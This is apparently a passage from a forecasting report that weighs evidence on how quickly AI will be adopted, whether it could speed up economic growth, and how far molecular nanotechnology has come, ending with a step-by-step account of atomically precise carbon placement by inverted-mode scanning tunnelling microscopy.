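Computers and the internet show that adoption has sped up, but also that fitting a curve too early can mislead. In US Census Bureau surveys, 8.2% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% in 2000, which implies about 29 years from 10% to 90%, hardly faster than factory motors. Home internet access rose from 18% in 1997 to 55% in 2003, which implies about 15 years. Extending the internet curve would have predicted 92% by 2011, but the Bureau found about 72%. The remaining households were older, poorer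 or less interested, so the pace of early adoption was a poor predictor of theirs.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito raise a broader objection to the method in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. Growth no longer followed a logistic curve once they measured how intensively people used each technology, not just whether they used it. The logistic formula is therefore reasonable for counting users, but less reliable for predicting when a technology will change how people work.

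### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When Narayanan presented the essay at a World Bank conference, he gave each stage its own measurements and limits on speed. He combined adoption and diffusion under one heading, but the distinction between them matters for interpreting the data.

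| Stage | AI example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps users | Making a capable system reliable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

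The stages also feed back into one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each improvement was safe on some roads before they could collect data on more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to resemble driving in this way. Much of what an AI would need to know about a workplace is unwritten or a trade secret, so developers can collect it only once customers are using the product.

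The strongest evidence of slow adoption in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from decisions that can seriously harm people. The paper cites about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as reoffending or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to want longer trials.

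The AI Futures Project disputes what the driving example shows. It argues that twenty years cannot be a natural limit, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and AI that learned from as little data as people do would not need that long. This is a fair point about learning, but a company may also have to prove that its cars are safer than human drivers. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so its cars would have to drive an enormous distance to show this. A regulator that demanded such proof would slow adoption even if the AI learned very quickly.

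Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing emphasises organisations more. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI mostly speeds up steps that earlier software had already made cheap, while regulation and other outside constraints delay the rest. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In law and scientific research, they expect competitors to use much of what they gain from AI to outdo each other, as when both sides in a lawsuit file longer briefs.

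They have also made clearer what would prove them wrong. They concede in the guide that their whole thesis might fail, most likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the research loop described in the previous section. In July 2026 Narayanan still called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities do.

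### Why AI might spread faster

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants sepsis prediction software must buy it, connect it to patient records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can simply type a treatment plan into a chatbot. Language models are therefore already used in hospitals, though they may never replace the older prediction tools.

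AI's most obvious advantage is that it runs on devices people already own. A household in 1995 had to buy an expensive computer before it could try the internet, whereas ChatGPT needed only a browser. The newsletter's guide accepts this, but argues that "deployment is not diffusion" and that instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. According to the guide, people notice the change because every new AI feature now makes them decide immediately whether to use it, a decision that high prices and slow rollouts used to postpone for years.

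The phones and laptops also rely on data centres to do the work, and these need more chips as use grows. But output of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it could support nine times as much use in about 2.4 years if each task kept needing the same amount of computing. Limits on chip production could delay a very sudden change, but they would not by themselves prevent an eight-year adoption curve.

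AI might also help to install itself, unlike electric motors, which could not rearrange the factories that used them. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required employers to redesign them. It could write the code that connects it to a company's old databases, draft the training material and answer employees' questions.

Some of this is already possible, but developers still send people to work with customers. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about applying pesticides. An AI installer also has no authority to approve its own access to medical records, change a union contract or accept liability. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help overcome such obstacles by influencing bureaucracies. That might be right, but fast adoption would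 then depend on having superintelligence first, so the argument gives anyone who doubts that step no reason to expect an early date.

The most important argument is that AI could act as a replacement worker. Companies hire people every week without reorganizing, because a new employee can read the same documents and attend the same meetings as the last one. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is already similar enough to people to fit in this way, as a paralegal does in a law firm. If AI became a full substitute, employers could adopt it without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of the remaining human workers left each year and AI filled every vacancy, it would hold about half the jobs after three years and about 90% after ten.

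Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a job is more than the tasks in its description. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged people to stop training radiologists, yet official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan adds that the reason doesn't seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI. Employers also need workers who rarely make disastrous mistakes. Both camps agreed in their Asterisk statement that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to book flights reliably.

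The disagreement here is mainly about when AI will be able to learn, adapt and work on its own as well as top humans. Even according to the same statement, AI will spread gradually until then. Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest that such AI does not exist yet, so the replacement-worker argument supports using a faster adoption curve for some future AI, but is only a weak reason to expect fast reorganisation around the AI of 2026.

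New firms might not wait for old ones to reorganise, since they have no existing staff, software or buildings to redesign. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber as a company that ignored its industry's rules and grew anyway. Uber began in New York in 2011 and by 2017 was providing more trips there than the city's yellow taxis. Those six years are much closer to the eight-year curve than the 30-year one, even though the business is regulated.

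But Uber's product was easy to try, and many people already owned cars and could drive. A new hospital or bank needs a licence, capital and customers' trust before it can compete. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect liability and the fear of a public backlash to restrain companies that give AI too much independence, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. This argument seems persuasive for medicine but less so for advertising, design or software, where a bad result usually does customers less harm. New firms will probably spread AI at very different rates in different industries.

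The AI Futures Project's scenario needs only three groups to adopt AI early: the AI companies, government officials and the military. The companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. The history of slow adoption is therefore a weak argument against the early arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, because Anthropic's staff can use Anthropic's models without waiting for the rest of the country. This reasoning gives much less support to a forecast of economic transformation, and the project concedes that factories and robots will face more barriers.

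Writers also disagree about whether past technologies are the right comparison. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace such disagreements to different readings of technological history. Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but sees history as a series of such curves, each steeper than the last. The shrinking lags before technologies arrive fit Kurzweil's picture, but the record on how deeply they are used does not.

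### Which curve present use resembles

Survey estimates of AI use vary widely because they measure different things. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The newsletter's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority used AI of some kind, including software that transcribes dictated notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The project also cites a rise in AI use among legal professionals from 19% to 79% in one year. Taken literally, that implies adoption going from 10% to 90% in less than two years. This pace is believable if the figures include anyone who has tried a chatbot, but very hard to believe as a measure of how quickly lawyers are changing the way they work.

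Official surveys of businesses are more consistent. Eurostat found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The US Census Bureau found that about 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. The Bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the reported share. The Eurostat figures and the US figures from before that change both imply that adoption takes about eight years to rise from 10% to 90%.

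Hours of use are a better measure of how much work involves AI than the number of users is. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and argued that by this measure AI might be spreading more slowly than personal computers had. A later round of the survey found that about 55% of adults used generative AI by August 2025, and that its share of working hours had risen to 5.7%, from 4.1% in November 2024.

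The table fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the first and last figures in each series.

| Series | Change | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 5% to 50%, 1899–1920 | 31 |
| Computers in US homes | 8.2% to 51%, 1984–2000 | 29 |
| Internet in US homes | 18% to 55%, 1997–2003 | 15 |
| EU firms using AI | 8% to 20%, 2023–2025 | 8 |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 4.1% to 5.7%, late 2024 to August 2025 | 9–10 |
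| US doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion | 11% to 12%, 2023–2024 | 45 |

Use by firms and hours of use are both growing faster than home internet access did in its fast years. The doctors' figure looks more like electrification, though a one-point change in one year could easily be noise. The AI series are also short and mostly near the bottom of the curve, where they give little information about the ceiling. If only 40% of European firms ever find AI useful, Eurostat's figures imply a faster rise that ends much sooner.

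ChatGPT's growth shows that a short series can make adoption look faster or slower than it is. A widely shared chart presented its first 100 million users, gained in about two months, as evidence of unprecedented adoption. The newsletter's guide objected that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users a year later, so growth had slowed sharply once curious early users ran out. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

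Revenue is growing faster than any series in the table. The AI Futures Project argues that what people will pay for AI may be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them. If revenue were a share of a market, the 4.1-fold annual growth in the group's revenue forecast would imply a rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. No earlier general-purpose technology is a good match. But the leading companies' revenue in late 2025 was only about 0.02% of the world economy, and a product can grow very quickly from such a small base without following the same curve later. Revenue also rises when a few heavy users, such as programmers, buy much more.

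User numbers, hours of use and revenue don't show whether an organisation has changed how it works. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the historian's newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Most have added it to what they already did, much as early factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. Even simple improvements can go unused. The newsletter's guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began switching models automatically.

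The AI Futures Project objects that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon and it still transformed shopping. That is true, but Amazon did so by building warehouses and delivery networks over many years, and that reorganisation is why shoppers spend so few minutes on it.

Direct evidence of reorganisation around AI is scarce. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. If the same proportion held among the 20% of EU firms that use AI, about 4% of all EU firms would have reorganised some work around it by 2025. This crude estimate probably overstates how many firms have reorganised thoroughly, because McKinsey's respondents often work for large companies and the 21% includes organisations that redesigned only some workflows.

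Starting from 4% of firms in 2025, an eight-year adoption curve reaches half of all firms in about 2031, and a 30-year curve does so in about 2047. Current growth in use supports the earlier date only if firms reorganise as quickly as they take up the tools, which factory owners did not do with electric motors. The comparison with factories would be much weaker if an AI could fill a vacancy without any reorganisation. A commenter quoted in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be an early sign of such a change.

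## Estimating when economic growth would change

Even if most firms reorganised some of their work around AI, the world economy could keep growing at its old rate of about 3% a year. AI would have to cut costs across a large share of the economy's work to raise that rate noticeably, and keep cutting them for growth to stay high. If AI raised output by 10% over a decade and then improved nothing further, growth would be about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then fall back.

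AI can also be widely used but save little money. A firm that replaces a worker with AI as soon as the AI is slightly cheaper saves almost nothing at first, and gains more only as the AI gets cheaper or better. Firms may spend some of the savings trying to outdo each other.

### Adding up the tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the total gain in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, using a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

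gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Early experiments with AI tools for writing and customer service suggested labour savings of about 27%, or 14.4% of the total cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the whole decade. Productivity gains also attract investment, so the effect on GDP is somewhat larger, at 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

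The formula's inputs are out of date. Those experiments tested chatbots that helped people with short pieces of work, but AI agents can now complete some software tasks that take people a day or more. If AI affected 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 20% over a decade, or nearly two percentage points a year. But the formula is an approximation for small changes. It assumes that each task's share of total cost is fixed, which is no longer reasonable once AI makes a large part of the economy's work nearly free.

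### The tasks that remain

When some tasks become very cheap, the others start to limit output. A hospital would still need nurses even if its paperwork were free and instant. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that work whose productivity doesn't improve takes up a growing share of spending. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of a task when it gets cheaper relative to others. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in a task's relative price raises its relative use by only about 5%.

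If all tasks have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work, x, that go into each task:

output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ x)

Suppose x starts at 1 for every task, so output is also 1. AI then does half the tasks in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1 ÷ x falls to zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets twice as much labour, so the average falls to 0.25 and output reaches 4 times its starting level. The last column shows how quickly this 4-fold rise, and the equivalent rises at other levels of automation, would have to happen for growth to average 30% a year.

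| Tasks that become free | Output if workers stay out of other tasks | Output if workers move | Years for the larger rise at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 18 |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 35 |

Automating the first half of all tasks would raise output much less than automating most of the second half. If AI took over one percentage point of tasks every year and workers moved freely, growth from this source would be 2% in the first year, 4% at the halfway point and about 23% when only a tenth of the tasks remained. Economic statistics would look ordinary for decades. If AI did no more than Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, it would raise output by only 5 to 10%, even if it were completely free.

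Improving AI at tasks it already does adds little to output. If AI made half of all tasks ten times as productive rather than free, and workers did not move to other tasks, output would rise 1.8-fold rather than double. However far it goes, progress in software engineering alone therefore cannot change growth much unless the software automates other work.

These results depend on the elasticity. Using the same kind of model, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that automating 90% of tasks raises output 32-fold instead of 100-fold if the elasticity is one third. They consider such a low value pessimistic, because estimates for the US economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour in general, and it may be harder to substitute one task for another. Erdil and Besiroglu also caution that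 automation is "free" only if there are enough chips to run the AI. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

### Why growth might accelerate

The bottleneck calculation gives a one-time rise in output, however large. The case for continuing rapid growth adds a feedback loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this loop operated for most of history, as more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Ideas are especially important because any number of people can use the same one at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same design as the first.

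Around 1880 the loop broke in the richest countries, because families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy could use its output to produce more AI workers, which it cannot do with human adults.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this in two equations:

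output = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ ÷ A^φ

A is technology, I is spending on research, and K is capital, which now includes the computers that run AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises as capital grows, and φ represents ideas getting harder to find, like the exponent b in the equation for software research. In the long run, technology rises as the λ/φ power of research spending. Growth therefore accelerates if

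λ/φ + β > 1

Estimates of λ/φ for the US economy are about 0.32. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, β is 1 and β + λ/φ is 1.32, so doubling capital and research spending eventually raises output 2.5-fold. Today people do most of the work and their number does not grow with output, so β counts only capital and is about 0.3. The sum is then at most 0.62, and growth does not accelerate.

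The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results are fragile, because diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. This is a good objection to models without research, but when a model includes research, growth can accelerate with an exponent as low as 0.68. Growth would not accelerate if land, energy, human-only work and other inputs that an economy cannot quickly expand made up about a third of production, or if research were less productive than it has been.

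Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year for a time without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. In their model this requires

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. If software ran as efficiently as the brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they estimated that enough hardware for one worker would cost about $15,000. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, which is normal for a rich country. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would bring the cost down again within a decade or so. The estimate leaves out robots, though, and that omission matters for any work outside an office.

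Both reports define explosive growth as roughly 30% a year. Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance of it this century by multiplying a more than 30% chance of developing capable enough AI in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow. For someone who now considers such AI almost certain by 2100, the same calculation gives a chance of more than one in three. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth was about as likely as not if AGI is developed this century. Other models give smaller effects. RAND compared AI that only assists people with AI that fully replaces them, and found that replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth, with a median of 2.6.

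### The long historical record

Forecasters have also tried to date an acceleration directly from the history of growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so another hundredfold acceleration would shorten the doubling time to about ten weeks. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a period might begin within a century. His caution seems right, since the pattern includes only two past transitions.

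Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead fitted a smooth curve to output since 10,000 BCE. Without its random shocks, the model is approximately

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 1.5 times as fast. The curve reaches infinity in a finite time, and the median year for this is 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, but thought it suggested that output might greatly increase or that the world economy might be less stable than economists usually assume.

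Recent growth does not fit this curve well. If growth follows the equation, the time left before infinity is 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate). Reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual figure. Growth of 3% would put the date at about 2080. An earlier curve of this type failed. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that world population would become infinite on November 13, 2026, but population growth slowed soon afterwards.

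Davidson argues that these curves assume more output produces more people, which stopped being true in the late nineteenth century. AI could make the assumption true again, but then the date of the acceleration would depend on when the AI arrives. The historical curves show that growth has sped up before, but they offer little help in predicting the year it will happen again.

### Epoch AI's simulation

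*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, is meant to estimate when economic growth would change by combining compute with economics. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and allows more copies of it to run. These copies, together with human labour and capital, produce output, some of which pays for more chips. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

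Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent rate of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it could do between 50 and 70%. They then made the model less favourable to AI by assuming that displaced workers never found other tasks, that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and that developers captured only part of the benefit of their research. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

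Growth is this high at 30% automation, despite the limits the bottleneck table seems to imply, mainly because automation happens quickly. At the model's default elasticity of about 0.6, making 30% of tasks free and moving their workers to the remaining tasks raises output about 2.5-fold. If this takes five years, growth averages 20% a year. The result therefore depends on AI spreading through nearly a third of the economy's work within a few years. The model includes no delay for adoption, and it lets AI without a body replace people in physical jobs.

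The model's default run also greatly overestimated early AI investment, projecting that the world would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Actual AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year even now. The run predicted 23% economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They recommend the model only for qualitative lessons. It suggests that Baumol effects alone are a weak reason to rule out rapid growth, but it is not a usable forecast of when growth would change.

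### Where the two camps differ

The largest disagreement is over how many tasks AI will take on, much of it about physical work. Epoch AI notes that people could do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely remotely. Suppose AI did 40% of all tasks for free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. Output would rise 1.7-fold if everyone else's work stayed the same, or 2.8-fold if office workers moved into physical jobs. Spread over 20 years, these gains would add only 3 to 5 percentage points to annual growth.

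The adoption curves from the previous section can turn this into dates. The table uses the same starting point, 1% of office work at the start of 2028. It treats office work as 40% of the world's tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on research or robots.

| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Do displaced workers move? | Extra growth first reaches 3 points a year | Peak extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
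| 8 years | Yes | 2031 | About 15 points, around 2037 |
| 8 years | No | 2033 | About 7 points, around 2037 |
| 30 years | Yes | 2054 | About 4 points, around 2061 |
| 30 years | No | Never | About 2 points, around 2061 |

An extra 3 percentage points would double the world's growth rate. The estimated date when that happens shifts by more than twenty years depending on the adoption curve. Growth stays below 30% a year in all of these cases, so explosive growth would require either capable robots or a great deal of new technology from AI research. A forecaster who expects AI to solve robotics soon after it automates research would expect growth to rise well above these figures.

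Regulation could keep people in jobs that AI is able to do. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since any country that allowed automation would gain so much. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers evaded both bans, and Britain repealed them by the 1840s. But Britain was trying to stop a technology from reaching other countries, which is much harder than restricting its use in a country's own hospitals and courts. The bottleneck table suggests that reserving a tenth of tasks for people would still allow a 100-fold rise in output, while reserving half would allow only a 4-fold rise. Work that customers want a person to do would limit output in the same way, and Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 5 to 10% of current tasks.

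Growth of 30% a year would also mean building factories, power stations and robots at about that rate. China's economy averaged nearly 10% growth a year for four decades by copying technology that already existed elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that 30% is only double the rate of about 15% that China reached in its best years, and that AI would help with the construction. They also calculate that sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy people use, and that towns and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. These figures make it unlikely that growth would soon reach a permanent physical limit, but they don't show how fast anyone can get permits, lay cables or open mines. Shortages of memory and packaging already limit chip output, which suggests that such delays will matter for at least the first few years.

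### Productivity, output and employment in late 2026

American productivity has recently grown quickly. On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised its estimate of third-quarter growth in nonfarm businesses' output per hour from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. These businesses produce most of the country's output. Their total output also grew at a 4.9% annual rate, while hours worked did not change.

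Over the whole year, productivity rose only 2.4% and output 2.6%, so productivity grew at a rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before the latest one. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* (2026) warned in January that quarterly figures often swing widely, though it described the underlying trend as firm. The estimates also keep changing. The bureau first put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9% and later raised it to 5.2%, but it must have lowered that figure since, or the latest quarter would not be the highest since 2020.

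Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. The increase of 0.8 percentage points a year is more than ten times what Acemoglu expected from AI. But the period began three years before ChatGPT, and the new rate is close to the long-run average, so AI cannot be the whole explanation and may be only a small part of it. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked the 2025 surge to businesses investing heavily in AI. Some of that link may come from construction, because building data centres adds to output even if the AI inside them never saves anyone time.

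Counting unmeasured benefits probably wouldn't reveal a large acceleration in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. In 2021 Davidson saw no sign of explosive growth in economic data and took this as a reason to doubt that it would arrive within about twenty years. This is weaker evidence if automation speeds up sharply, because in the bottleneck calculation, growth stays modest until AI can do most tasks.

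Employment figures do not show mass replacement of workers either. Hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2% over the year and have grown 0.4% a year since 2019. Nearly flat hours alongside rising output could mean that firms are using AI instead of hiring, but slow growth in the number of available workers could produce the same pattern. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year, so whatever is raising productivity elsewhere has not yet raised it in factories.

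Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) drew attention to the same gap between output and pay. Hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year after inflation, according to the bureau's figures. Models in which AI replaces labour predict a falling share because more income goes to the owners of the machines. But the share was falling long before AI could do office work, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose 18.7% over the year, which could reflect higher prices as well as lower labour costs.

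## Judging how far molecular nanotechnology has come

AI forecasters can extrapolate from measurements of a technology that already works. Molecular nanotechnology has no products, sales or benchmark scores, so a forecaster has to start from laboratory experiments and judge how much is still missing.

### What would have to exist

The most basic requirement for molecular nanotechnology is a tool that reliably bonds a chosen atom or molecule at a chosen place. Chemists would then have to use such tools to build solid three-dimensional structures, not just patterns on a surface. Those structures would have to work as parts of machines, such as bearings, motors and arms. And the machines would have to build more machines, because a single one would take far too long to make anything large enough to see.

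A 2007 working group report from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies, adds that the process becomes more valuable as it can make larger and more complex products and use a wider range of materials. A tool that could place only one kind of molecule on one kind of surface would have few uses.

One of these capabilities doesn't imply the others. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, points out that a molecular motor doesn't have to be able to build anything, and that a factory doesn't have to copy itself, just as a chip plant doesn't make chip plants. News of a "molecular machine" is therefore weak evidence that molecular manufacturing is close.

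### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

In his 1981 paper, Drexler noted that living cells already build proteins to a molecular plan, and suggested that chemists who could design new proteins could use them to make machinery that positions reactive molecules. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he described a desktop factory that this might lead to. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices of many sizes. The smallest devices would join molecules by mechanosynthesis, and larger ones would assemble the results into bigger parts. The factory's products could include more factories.

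Drexler expected such a factory to produce a million times as much for its weight as one with parts a million times larger, because the smaller parts could repeat their motions about a million times as often. He calculated that, with well-chosen reactants, each device could carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that controlling every atom in a reaction would take many tiny "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued the point.

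Drexler replied that his designs had no fingers. He said that an assembler, like an enzyme, would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce silicon crystals, steel or most other materials that modern technology depends on. He argued that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had found.

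Drexler said that machines could bring molecules together in the right position, which would also prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, he said, the designer could change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose something else to build. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

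Smalley's claim about water was the weakest part of his case. In a 2004 letter, which the Foresight Institute reprinted as *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. The short list was a more serious objection, because only experiments could answer it and chemists had done very few.

### The National Academies' verdict

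The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess whether molecular-scale manufacturing was feasible. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a larger National Research Council review, found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science. It did not call his proposal impossible, but it found that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and the committee found that building the proposed structures would take tools that "do not yet exist".

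The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rate, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve, or which research was most likely to lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally. Forecasters can't use this conclusion to rule out molecular manufacturing or to estimate when it will arrive.

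### How CBN places two carbon atoms

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by a banknote printer, has since done experiments of the kind the committee wanted. In 2019 the Government of Canada announced $40 million for the company's plan to become the first to commercialise manufacturing at the atomic level. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, put the cost of the whole project at $220 million over five years. Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler cited in the 2003 letters, is a researcher at the company.

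CBN's method is a variation on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a sharp tip very close to a surface and measures the current that flows across the gap. These measurements reveal individual atoms. Researchers have also used the tip to move atoms since 1990. But they usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes it hard to use the tip as a reactant in a controlled chemical reaction.

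Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. They build on a clean, flat terrace of silicon, tens of nanometres across, at the end of the moving probe. Tall molecules scattered over the surface below act as the sharp tips. Passing the probe over one of these molecules produces an image of the building site. Moving to another molecule is like fitting a new tip of known structure.

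The same molecules serve as tools. Each has a rigid cage, mostly of carbon, that stands on three legs. At the top of the cage is a germanium atom that holds a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap. In the first demonstration, the researchers removed the cap and used the exposed carbon to pull a single hydrogen atom off the silicon, which worked in 27 of 28 trials. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the tool to add carbon:

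1. They start with silicon covered in hydrogen and use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
2. Away from the building site, they raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off a fresh molecule.
3. They line up the exposed carbon pair with the midpoint between the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero, so that no current drives the reaction.
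4. They bring the two sides together and pull them apart again. Each approach goes 50 trillionths of a metre deeper than the last, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and they take an image after each one.
5. When the approach is deep enough, the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the two sides separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the pair stays on the silicon. According to the researchers' simulations, its free end then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
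6. They move to an unused molecule and take a new image to check the result.

All of this happens at about 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, in an ultra-high vacuum. The pressure in the first demonstration was less than a trillionth of the atmosphere's.

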